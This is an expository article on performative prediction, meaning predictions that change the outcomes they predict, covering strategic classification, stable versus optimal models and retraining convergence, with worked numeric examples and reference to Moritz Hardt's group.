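# Performative Prediction in the Work of Moritz Hardt's Social Foundations of Computation Department

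## What performative prediction is and where it came from

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore shows it near the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be self-negating, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route and drivers switch to it, making the traffic heavier. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey by two of the field's founders, which uses the word *performativity* for the causal influence of a prediction on its own target. The word comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a performative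 utterance performs an act instead of describing one. For example, a person who says "I apologize" has apologized by saying it.

For a long time, machine learning did not account for a model's effect on the data it predicts. The usual approach is to collect data, fit a model, and assume that new cases will come from the same distribution. If using the model changes that distribution, accuracy on the old data is a poor guide to accuracy after release. Economists had encountered this problem much earlier, in forecasts of prices and elections.

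### Can a published forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that changes the outcome, so the forecast is no longer accurate. He thought this made forecasting social events fundamentally different from forecasting natural ones.

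In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) analysed market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. The same year, Herbert Simon analysed elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the underdog. If y is the published forecast and R(y) is the outcome after people react to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then the forecast comes true when R(y) = y. The three economists showed that at least one such y exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

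Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will receive a share y of the vote, and the candidate then receives R(y) = 0.3 + 0.5y. A forecast of 0.4 produces 0.5 and a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.7, so both are wrong, but a forecast of 0.6 comes true. If voters instead favor the underdog, with R(y) = 0.9 − 0.5y, the forecast that comes true is again 0.6. At least one forecast comes true whenever R is continuous. Because outcomes stay between 0 and 1, the gap R(y) − y cannot be negative at y = 0 or positive at y = 1, so a continuous gap must be zero for some y from 0 to 1. Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. For example, if everyone stays at home when the forecast turnout is one half or more, and everyone votes when it is less, no forecast of turnout comes true.

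This answers Morgenstern's logical objection, but a forecaster who wants to publish the right number still faces the practical difficulty of knowing R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that R includes how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the election example react half as strongly, so that R(y) = 0.3 + 0.25y, the correct forecast drops to 0.4, and a pollster who still publishes 0.6 sees a result of 0.45. How widely the existence result applies is also in doubt. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

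### Strategic classification

In the 1954 argument, one published number changes one aggregate outcome, but a classifier that decides who gets a loan or a school place gives each person a separate reason to react. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters (2015; published in 2016), models this as a game. Its opening example is school admission. The number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with success at school, so an admissions board might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

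The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which labels every possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who has true features x, sees f and may switch to other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). Going from rejection to acceptance is a gain of 2, so Contestant switches only if that brings acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when the label f gives to x′ is the correct label for the original features x.

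Suppose the board wants to admit children from households with at least 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.1, and admission is worth 2. A family will then buy up to nineteen books to get in, because a twentieth would use up the whole gain. If the board publishes a bar of 100, every household that starts with 81 or more gets in. If it publishes a bar of 119, exactly the households that start with 100 or more get in. Raising the bar by the number of books families are willing to buy therefore prevents gaming from changing who is admitted, but a deserving family with 100 books now has to buy nineteen more only to get in.

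How well this trick generalizes depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues call a cost *separable* if it has the form c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. The cost in the book example is separable because it is the price of the additional books. With separable costs, Jury needs to search only over thresholds, a one-dimensional problem, and an efficient algorithm can use labelled examples to get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. This holds even for target rules that are computationally hard to learn in the ordinary setting. The method extends to a cost that is the minimum of k separable ones, but its running time grows exponentially in k. Every cost function on a finite population can be written this way, but k can be enormous.

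For general costs, coming close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if the cost is a metric (an ordinary distance) and Jury knows the correct label of every member of the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a broad class of local-search problems.

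Jury's payoff also treats every change of features as gaming, which is a modelling choice. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes that some changes are real improvements. For example, a student who studies more to meet the bar becomes a better candidate, and a school would not want to discourage that.

### Agents who miss the mark

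Researchers in the group most sharply criticized the assumption that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) first works out what the data would look like if this were true. Each person would either move exactly up to the threshold or not move at all, so the data should show a spike at the threshold and an empty stretch just below it.

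Real data mostly do not show the jumps at decision thresholds that the theory predicts. In a 2003 set of American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, the distribution looks continuous across the whole range, even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points. New York's high-school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but this was because teachers raised some failing scores to passing during grading, and the jumps disappeared after a grading reform in 2012. The teachers had the full knowledge of the rule and full control over the score that the theory requires, while the students had neither.

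The credit-score evidence is weaker than it first appears because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues note, lenders also use other information and different cutoffs. A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight provides more direct evidence. Participants used an app that paid them if it predicted that they had a high income. Those who saw the coefficients of the prediction rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied widely. Those who did not see the coefficients often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

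Two further objections concern the consequences of the assumption. First, in a simple one-dimensional setting, if any fraction of the population, however small, does not respond, there is no longer a threshold that retraining would leave unchanged. Second, among all models of behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody is worse off under a lower bar, the perfectly rational one leads the decision-maker to set the highest bar. It therefore also maximizes the *social burden*, the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. In the example of the nineteen unread books, if most families would never have bought any, the board has raised its bar to guard against purchases that most families would not have made.

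They propose *noisy response* as an alternative. Each person still weighs benefit against cost, but responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ, where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. Some people overshoot the threshold and some fall short. The spike and the gap disappear, nobody incurs a cost greater than the value of acceptance, and behavior approaches that of perfectly rational agents as σ shrinks to zero. In the one-dimensional setting, with a cost equal to the distance moved, the resulting social burden is strictly lower than with perfectly rational agents. A decision-maker could also estimate σ without deploying anything, by surveying how people perceive the rule. The observations above are stronger evidence against perfectly rational agents than for this particular kind of noise, whose support comes from proofs and simulations.

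### The distribution map

A year before this critique, *Performative Prediction* had already offered a different way around the problem that needs no account of individual behaviour. The paper, first released in 2020 (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), kept the standard framework of machine learning and changed one part of it.

A model here is a vector of parameters θ. Its *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly it does on a single data point z, which consists of features and an outcome; squared error is a common choice. Ordinary theory asks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and his co-authors' replacement for that fixed distribution is the *distribution map* D, the rule that gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment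 produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters affect the performative risk through both the loss and the data. In the pollster's problem, suppose the model is a single number θ, the forecast, and the result scatters around 0.3 + 0.5θ with a fixed variance. The expected squared error is then (0.3 − 0.5θ)² plus that variance. The squared term is 0.01 for a forecast of 0.4 and zero for a forecast of 0.6. In this example, the forecast that comes true also has the lowest risk, but in general the *stable* model, which retraining returns unchanged, differs from the *optimal* model, which has the lowest performative risk.

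Nothing useful follows if D can do anything whatever, so the theory puts a limit on how strongly the data react. The map has *sensitivity* ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the ordinary distance between the two parameter vectors. W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance carried. In the election example, raising θ by 0.1 shifts the whole distribution by 0.05, so ε = 0.5. With ε = 0, the distribution does not change with θ and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

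There are also two conditions on the loss. The loss is *strongly convex*, with constant γ, if it curves upwards as a function of the parameters at least as much as a parabola of curvature γ everywhere. It is *smooth*, with constant β, if its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point. The squared error (y − θ)² has γ = 2 and β = 2. The loss that counts wrong classifications has neither property, which is one reason results for yes-or-no decisions, such as those of Jagadeesan and colleagues, need separate arguments.

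Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. In this case, a data point from D(θ) consists of the features a person from the original population has after making their best response to θ, together with that person's old outcome. The credit-scoring simulation in the 2020 paper uses a map of this kind. But D can also describe a bank that predicts a customer will default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. There the outcome changes even though nobody has gamed the model. The drawback of this generality is that Perdomo and colleagues assume the decision-maker normally does not know D, and a distribution map alone, unlike a cost function, gives no way to calculate how people will respond to a model before its release.

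The main simplification is that the map depends only on the currently deployed model, not on earlier ones. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment always reacts to θ as if it were the first model deployed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. A bank that returned to an old credit model would see the same distribution of applicants as before, as if they had forgotten everything they had since learned about credit scores. Later researchers have studied versions in which earlier deployments matter, but the basic results apply to the version in which they don't.

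### Berkeley, then Tübingen

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt were all at the University of California, Berkeley, when they wrote the 2020 paper. The 2021 critique of rational agents also came from Berkeley. Hardt now directs the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The department existed by June 2023, when it published the news item *Celestine Mendler-Dünner becomes fellow of Elisabeth-Schiemann-Kolleg* (2023).

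Mendler-Dünner spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley and two as a group leader in Hardt's department, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Celestine Mendler-Dünner*. She then joined that institute, a separate organization launched in 2023, as one of its first principal investigators and led its Algorithms and Society group. In September 2026 she left for a professorship at ETH Zurich, keeping a fellowship in Tübingen for another year, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *From first PI to full professor*. Perdomo has continued to work with Hardt, including on a study of early-warning scores in Wisconsin's public schools.

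Strategic classification, the distribution map and noisy response are therefore not the department's work, although Hardt contributed to all three. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* page lists later work by the group, including statistical tests for performative effects, a model of a digital platform as a dynamic system, and the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, which *Statistical Science* published in August 2025. The 1954 theorem and the objections to it came from economists with no connection to the group. Podimata, at MIT, and Kehrenberg and colleagues, most of them in the Basque Country, are also outside the group. They credit Hardt and his co-authors with introducing strategic classification and the 2020 paper with starting the field.

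## Stable models and optimal models

Because deploying a model changes the data, "the best model" can mean two things: the one that best fits the data its own deployment has produced, or the one that would have the lowest loss if every model were judged on the data it would produce. To keep these apart, let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of a model θ on the data that appear once somebody deploys a model φ. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

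- A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) than θ_PS itself.
- A model θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)) than θ_PO.

A stable model has the lowest risk of all models when they are all evaluated on the distribution that the stable model produces. An optimal model minimizes the performative risk, PR(θ), which is a model's risk on the distribution that it produces itself. If the data do not react to the model, there is only one distribution and the two definitions coincide.

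A bank can check whether its credit model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting the best model it can to those data, and comparing the two models' losses on them. If the new model is no better, the old one is stable. There is no such check for optimality, which depends on how every other model would do on data that nobody has yet seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data collected at a stable point, even if a different model would have a much lower loss once in use.

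### A coin that reacts to its forecast

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin actually lands heads with probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is its bias without any forecast and ε is the strength of its reaction to the forecast. The model's slope is therefore θ and the true slope is μ + εθ. The loss is squared error, and the performative risk works out as

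PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A model is stable if its slope θ equals the true slope that results from deploying it, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The table compares these two models with one fitted before any deployment, when the true slope was 0.2. It splits each model's risk into the coin's randomness and the penalty for the wrong slope.

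| Model | θ | True slope after deployment | Loss from randomness | Loss from wrong slope | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

When X is +1, the optimal model predicts heads with probability 83.3%, but the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower loss than the stable model, whose forecasts are exactly right, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the coin's probabilities moved away from forecasts instead, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model would understate the true slope (0.143 against 0.171), because a more extreme forecast would make the coin fairer.

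### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner generalize this with an identity. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's loss on present data, and lowering it is *learning*, which is what machine learning ordinarily does. The term in brackets is the change in the candidate's loss when its deployment changes the data, and lowering that is *steering*. For example, a video platform can learn what its visitors like, or steer them towards videos that better suit its objective.

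Suppose the stable coin model is in use and the optimal one is the candidate. On existing data the candidate's loss is 0.1944, which is 0.0069 worse than the stable model's. Deploying it then lowers its loss by 0.0111, for a net gain of 0.0042. Anyone who tested the optimal model only on existing data would therefore reject it. How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people's data, which performative power measures.

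### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data react weakly enough. Besides strong convexity (γ) and sensitivity (ε), the theorem needs a constant L_z such that a model's loss on a data point changes by at most L_z times any change in that point. Every stable model and every optimal model then satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

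The proof compares the effects of learning and steering. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. When each model is measured on its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so the change of data must lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. The change can lower it by at most L_zεd. So γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which rearranges to the bound. In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1, γ and L_z are both 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083.

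The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, and deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ. Take β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ². The stable model is θ = 0, with a risk of 0, while the optimal models at the two ends have a risk of −25. Retraining converges to the stable model, so a firm that kept retraining would settle on the worst model. Widening the range makes the gap in risk arbitrarily large. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the stable and optimal models are within 15 of each other, and no model in this range is more than 10 from the stable one.

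In a less extreme example from the same paper, outcomes have a fixed mean, say 10, and a standard deviation of εθ, so a higher forecast θ makes outcomes more variable. With half the squared error as the loss, the stable forecast is 10 however strongly outcomes react to the forecast. If ε = 0.5, the optimal forecast is 8, which lowers the risk from 12.5 to 10.

### Is a low performative risk worth having?

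The economists of the 1950s wanted a forecast that would still be right after publication. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that such a forecast can always be found efficiently, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range and predictions affect only outcomes, not features. He measures accuracy by a form of *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of a chosen collection of groups and prediction levels.

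Perdomo's method starts from online forecasting algorithms that stay calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes. This guarantee also covers outcomes that react to the forecast. He converts the algorithm's successive outputs into a single predictor that may choose its forecasts at random. The predictor's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, as in ordinary learning, even if outcomes react discontinuously to the forecast. In the earlier turnout example, where people vote only if the forecast is below one half, no fixed forecast comes true, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 49% and 50% will see an average turnout of 50%, close to the average forecast of 49.5%.

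But each of those forecasts is off by about half the electorate, and Perdomo argues against treating this kind of accuracy as the goal. He shows that a predictor can pass every such test, and therefore be stable, while explaining none of the variance in outcomes and having the highest performative risk of all. For example, if an event's probability always equals the published forecast, a forecast of ½ is perfectly calibrated but has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst possible, while a forecast of 0 or 1 is equally well calibrated and has no error.

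Performative risk ranks those forecasts, but it ranks 0 and 1 equally. If the event is a student failing an exam, a correct forecast of certain failure scores the same as a correct forecast of certain success. A low performative risk is therefore desirable only if the loss reflects which outcomes people want, and squared error does not.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for undesirable data to the loss. Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate of θ and, because its interest rates follow the forecast, the actual rate averages 0.1 + 0.5θ with a fixed variance. With squared error alone, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 0.2. If the bank adds a penalty of 0.1 times the default rate, the optimal forecast drops to 0.1 and defaults fall from 20% to 15%, but the bank then publishes a forecast it knows is too low. The stable forecast stays at 0.2, because retraining treats the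 data as given and a penalty that depends only on the data does not change which forecast minimizes the loss.

### Searching for an optimum

Nobody can see the data a model leads to until the model is released, so searching for the optimum requires deployments. The simplest method, derivative-free search, releases slightly altered versions of the current model, measures their losses, and moves in the direction that lowers the risk. It reliably leads to the optimum if the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, but a convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk. In the coin example with μ = −0.3 and ε = 0.75, the performative risk is 0.25 + 0.6θ − 0.5θ², a hill that peaks at θ = 0.6. A search that starts at θ = 0.7 and only goes downhill ends at θ = 1, with a risk of 0.35, while the optimum is θ = 0, with a risk of 0.25.

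Miller and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Besides the usual assumptions on the loss and the sensitivity, they require *mixture dominance*, which means that when one model lies between two others, the middle model's data must give any fixed model an expected loss no higher than the corresponding mixture of the other two models' data. The performative risk is then convex with constant γ − 2εβ, so it is bowl-shaped as long as ε is at most γ/(2β). (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey swaps γ and β in this constant, apparently by mistake.) For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is ε = ½.

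Some problems are convex no matter how strongly the data react to the model. In the pollster's problem, the result averages 0.3 + 0.5θ, and the squared gap between forecast and result is convex in θ whatever number replaces 0.5.

Even with convexity, derivative-free search needs on the order of d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of model parameters. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for *location families*, in which deploying θ shifts every data point by a fixed linear function of θ. The decision-maker first deploys random models and estimates the shift by least squares, then deploys a model with all parameters at zero and collects data, and then computes the best model from simulated data. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the method needs on the order of d/Δ samples. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is roughly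 a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring constants.

They tested both methods on the credit-scoring simulator from the 2020 paper. When applicants reacted weakly, the two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining. When applicants reacted very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and derivative-free search failed. The simulator favors the two-stage method, however, because its applicants respond in exactly the linear way the method assumes.

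*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when the assumed reaction is wrong. The procedure it analyzes is to fit a model of the distribution map and optimize as if the model were true. The paper shows that the resulting risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most twice the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. The statistical error shrinks like 1/√n with sample size n for a broad class of problems. The misspecification error comes from assuming the wrong kind of reaction, and collecting more data does not remove it.

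Their coin example shows that a wrong model can still be useful. The coin has no features, θ is the forecast probability of heads, and the true probability is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ, and fits b by deploying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the fitted b approaches 0.325 and the forecaster publishes 0.964. This forecast has a risk of 0.117, compared with 0.194 for the stable forecast of 0.736 and a lowest possible risk of 0.100. The same reasoning applies to strategic classification. If a model is wrong about the behaviour of only a fraction p of the population, misspecification adds at most 4p times the largest possible loss to the risk.

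*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis from risk to parameters. It bounds the distance between the computed and true optima if either the true or the modelled risk is strongly convex.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, assume neither convexity nor a particular form of reaction. They treat the search as a *bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Each model is a machine, and the aim is to keep the total excess loss small along the way. An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn only the risk of each model it deployed. It could then bound the risk of an untried model θ′ by assuming that risk changes at a limited rate:

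PR(θ′) lies within (L_θ + L_zε)‖θ − θ′‖ of PR(θ),

where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. But deploying θ yields a sample of the whole distribution D(θ), and the decision-maker knows the loss function, so they can calculate how θ′ would do on those same data. The only remaining uncertainty is how the data would change if θ′ replaced θ:

PR(θ′) lies within L_zε‖θ − θ′‖ of Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

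In the original coin example, with θ between 0 and 1, L_θ is 3 and L_zε is 0.4. Suppose the forecaster has deployed only θ = 0.25, with enough data to know the resulting distribution, and wonders about θ′ = 0.75. The ordinary bound places its risk within 1.7 of 0.1875, which is useless. On the data already collected, θ′ has a loss of 0.4375, so the tighter bound places its risk between 0.2375 and 0.6375. Even the lower figure is above 0.1875, so the forecaster can rule out θ′ without ever deploying it. (Its actual risk is 0.2875.)

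The algorithm repeats this on ever finer grids of models, discarding those that cannot be optimal. As ε approaches zero, its total excess loss after T deployments grows only like √T, as expected when there is only one distribution to learn. For larger ε, the method can be very slow. The final model's excess risk shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters. With d = 10, halving that risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments, whereas halving the statistical error of Lin and Zrnic's method takes four times as much data. Using the bandit method also requires knowing ε, or at least an upper limit on it, in advance.

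All of these methods learn from data that their own deployments have changed. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their analysis of German employment records, the more job seekers predictions send into training programs, the weaker the guarantee that a model's performance on a sample will carry over to the whole population.

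## When repeated retraining settles down

Companies can retrain a model without knowing how it affects the data, and they already do so routinely when their data change. Each round of retraining replaces the current model θ with G(θ), the model with the lowest loss on the data that θ produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the strong convexity of the loss and β is its smoothness. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and the distance to the stable value of 0.25 falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

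The proof takes any two models, θ and φ, and evaluates the gradient of the loss at G(φ), the model that retraining returns after φ is deployed.

1. On the data that φ produces, the average gradient at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) minimizes the loss on those data.
2. On the data that θ produces, the average gradient at the same point is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and moving a data point changes the gradient by at most β times the distance moved.
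3. By strong convexity, that gradient is also at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ), the minimizer on θ's data. So γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, the steps between rounds shrink geometrically, so the models converge. There cannot then be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged, but it must bring any two models closer together.

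### Two ways to fail

The loss must be strongly convex. In ordinary learning, strong convexity only speeds up convergence, but here retraining may never converge if the loss is merely convex. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to 0.001θ. If the first model is 0.01, outcomes are positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Outcomes then turn negative, the next model is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. This happens because the loss has no curvature in θ, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

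The limit on ε is also tight. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with β = γ = 1 in which retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining with ε = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With ε = 1 it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2 a stable model exists at −1, but retraining moves away from it, giving 1, 3, 7 and so on.

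### A simulated bank

These examples are worst cases, and retraining may behave better on a particular problem. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation that combined real loan records with invented reactions by applicants. The records covered 18,357 people, with 10 features each, and about 45% of the people had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of the features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. A bank predicted defaults by logistic regression, and each applicant's best response was to shift each of the three features by ε times its coefficient in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk.

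Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per deployment instead of fitting the model fully, also converged for small ε, even though none of the values met the stricter condition under which the paper had proved that it converges.

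Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later proved that γ/β is also the right limit for gradient descent, and calculated it as about 0.011 for this simulator. Yet in experiments at ε = 100, roughly 9,000 times the limit, they found the stable model by retraining until it converged. Staying below the limit is therefore far from necessary for convergence here. One reason is that the logistic loss is not strongly convex by itself, so γ reflects only a small penalty that the simulated bank adds to it.

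### Retraining from samples

The theorem assumes that each fit uses the whole distribution, but a real decision-maker has only samples. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point. *Greedy deploy* releases the model after every adjustment. *Lazy deploy* makes many adjustments between releases. The number of data points it uses after the k-th release grows like k^p, where the decision-maker chooses p.

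Both methods converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β. To bring the expected squared distance down to 1/N, greedy deploy needs on the order of N releases and N samples. Lazy deploy needs on the order of N^(1/p) releases and roughly N^((p+1)/p) samples. For N = 10,000, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Method | Releases | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deploy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy deploy, p = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
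| Lazy deploy, p = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

(Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey gives the number of lazy releases as N^p, which would be 100 million for p = 2. The exponent appears to be upside down.)

The better choice also depends on how strongly the released model affects the data. Greedy deploy behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a loss with curvature γ − εβ instead of γ. If γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.9, that curvature is 0.1, and the guarantee requires about 100 times as many releases as it would without feedback. Lazy deploy avoids this slowdown because the data stay fixed between releases. In the credit simulator, greedy deploy did better at ε = 0.001 and lazy deploy did much better at ε = 100.

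*Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) explains why gradient descent works even though every step changes the data. The method is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the loss over the data that the stable model would produce, with a bias that vanishes as the current model approaches the stable one. Nobody can sample those data before finding the stable model, but the gradient on current data differs from the gradient on those data by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model.

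For the coin at θ = 0, the gradient is −0.5 on the stable model's data and −0.4 on current data. At θ = 0.2, the two gradients are −0.1 and −0.08. The bias, which is the difference between them, has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02, and the steps move θ toward the stable model throughout. In general, the gradient on the stable model's data is at least γ times the distance to the stable model in size, so it is larger than the bias whenever ε < γ/β. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao extend this argument to a wide range of standard algorithms. They also modify these algorithms so that the number of deployments grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, without losing sample efficiency.

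### Past the threshold

Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable model still exists when the data react more strongly, provided that the loss is convex and continuous, the set of allowed models is bounded and closed, and the data have finite sensitivity. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one, even approximately, is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a general polynomial-time method. Finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is among the hardest problems in the class.

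The proof encodes other hard problems in the way the data react to the model. Suppose the problem is to find a point that a complicated map T leaves unchanged. If deploying θ moves every data point to (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), retraining with a squared loss returns exactly that point, so a model is stable only if T(θ) = θ. When λ is small, the data points move almost exactly as θ does, so the sensitivity is barely above 1 however complicated T is, but the stable model must be found more precisely. For an accuracy of 0.001, the problem is already hard with εβ/γ no higher than about 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift is affine (a linear function plus a constant).

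The paper also shows that an efficient algorithm exists in a very narrow band above 1, although that algorithm isn't plain retraining. Beyond that band, any method that gets information about the data only by querying the result of retraining needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This lower bound holds whether or not PPAD problems are hard.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show how to reach stability efficiently without restricting how the data change in response to the model. They allow the decision-maker to choose at random among several models. This random mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

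Their method uses *no-regret* algorithms. Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the current model. Like the guarantee for Perdomo's calibrated forecasts, this one also holds when the data depend on the model. If the decision-maker picks uniformly at random from all the models the algorithm produced, no single model can improve on this mixture by more than the average regret, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

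In the earlier turnout example, where people vote only if the forecast is below one half, ordinary retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead fits each forecast to all past elections, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and they approach 0.5. Turnout is 100% about half the time and zero otherwise, so no fixed forecast does better than 0.5 on the pooled results, and the mixture is stable.

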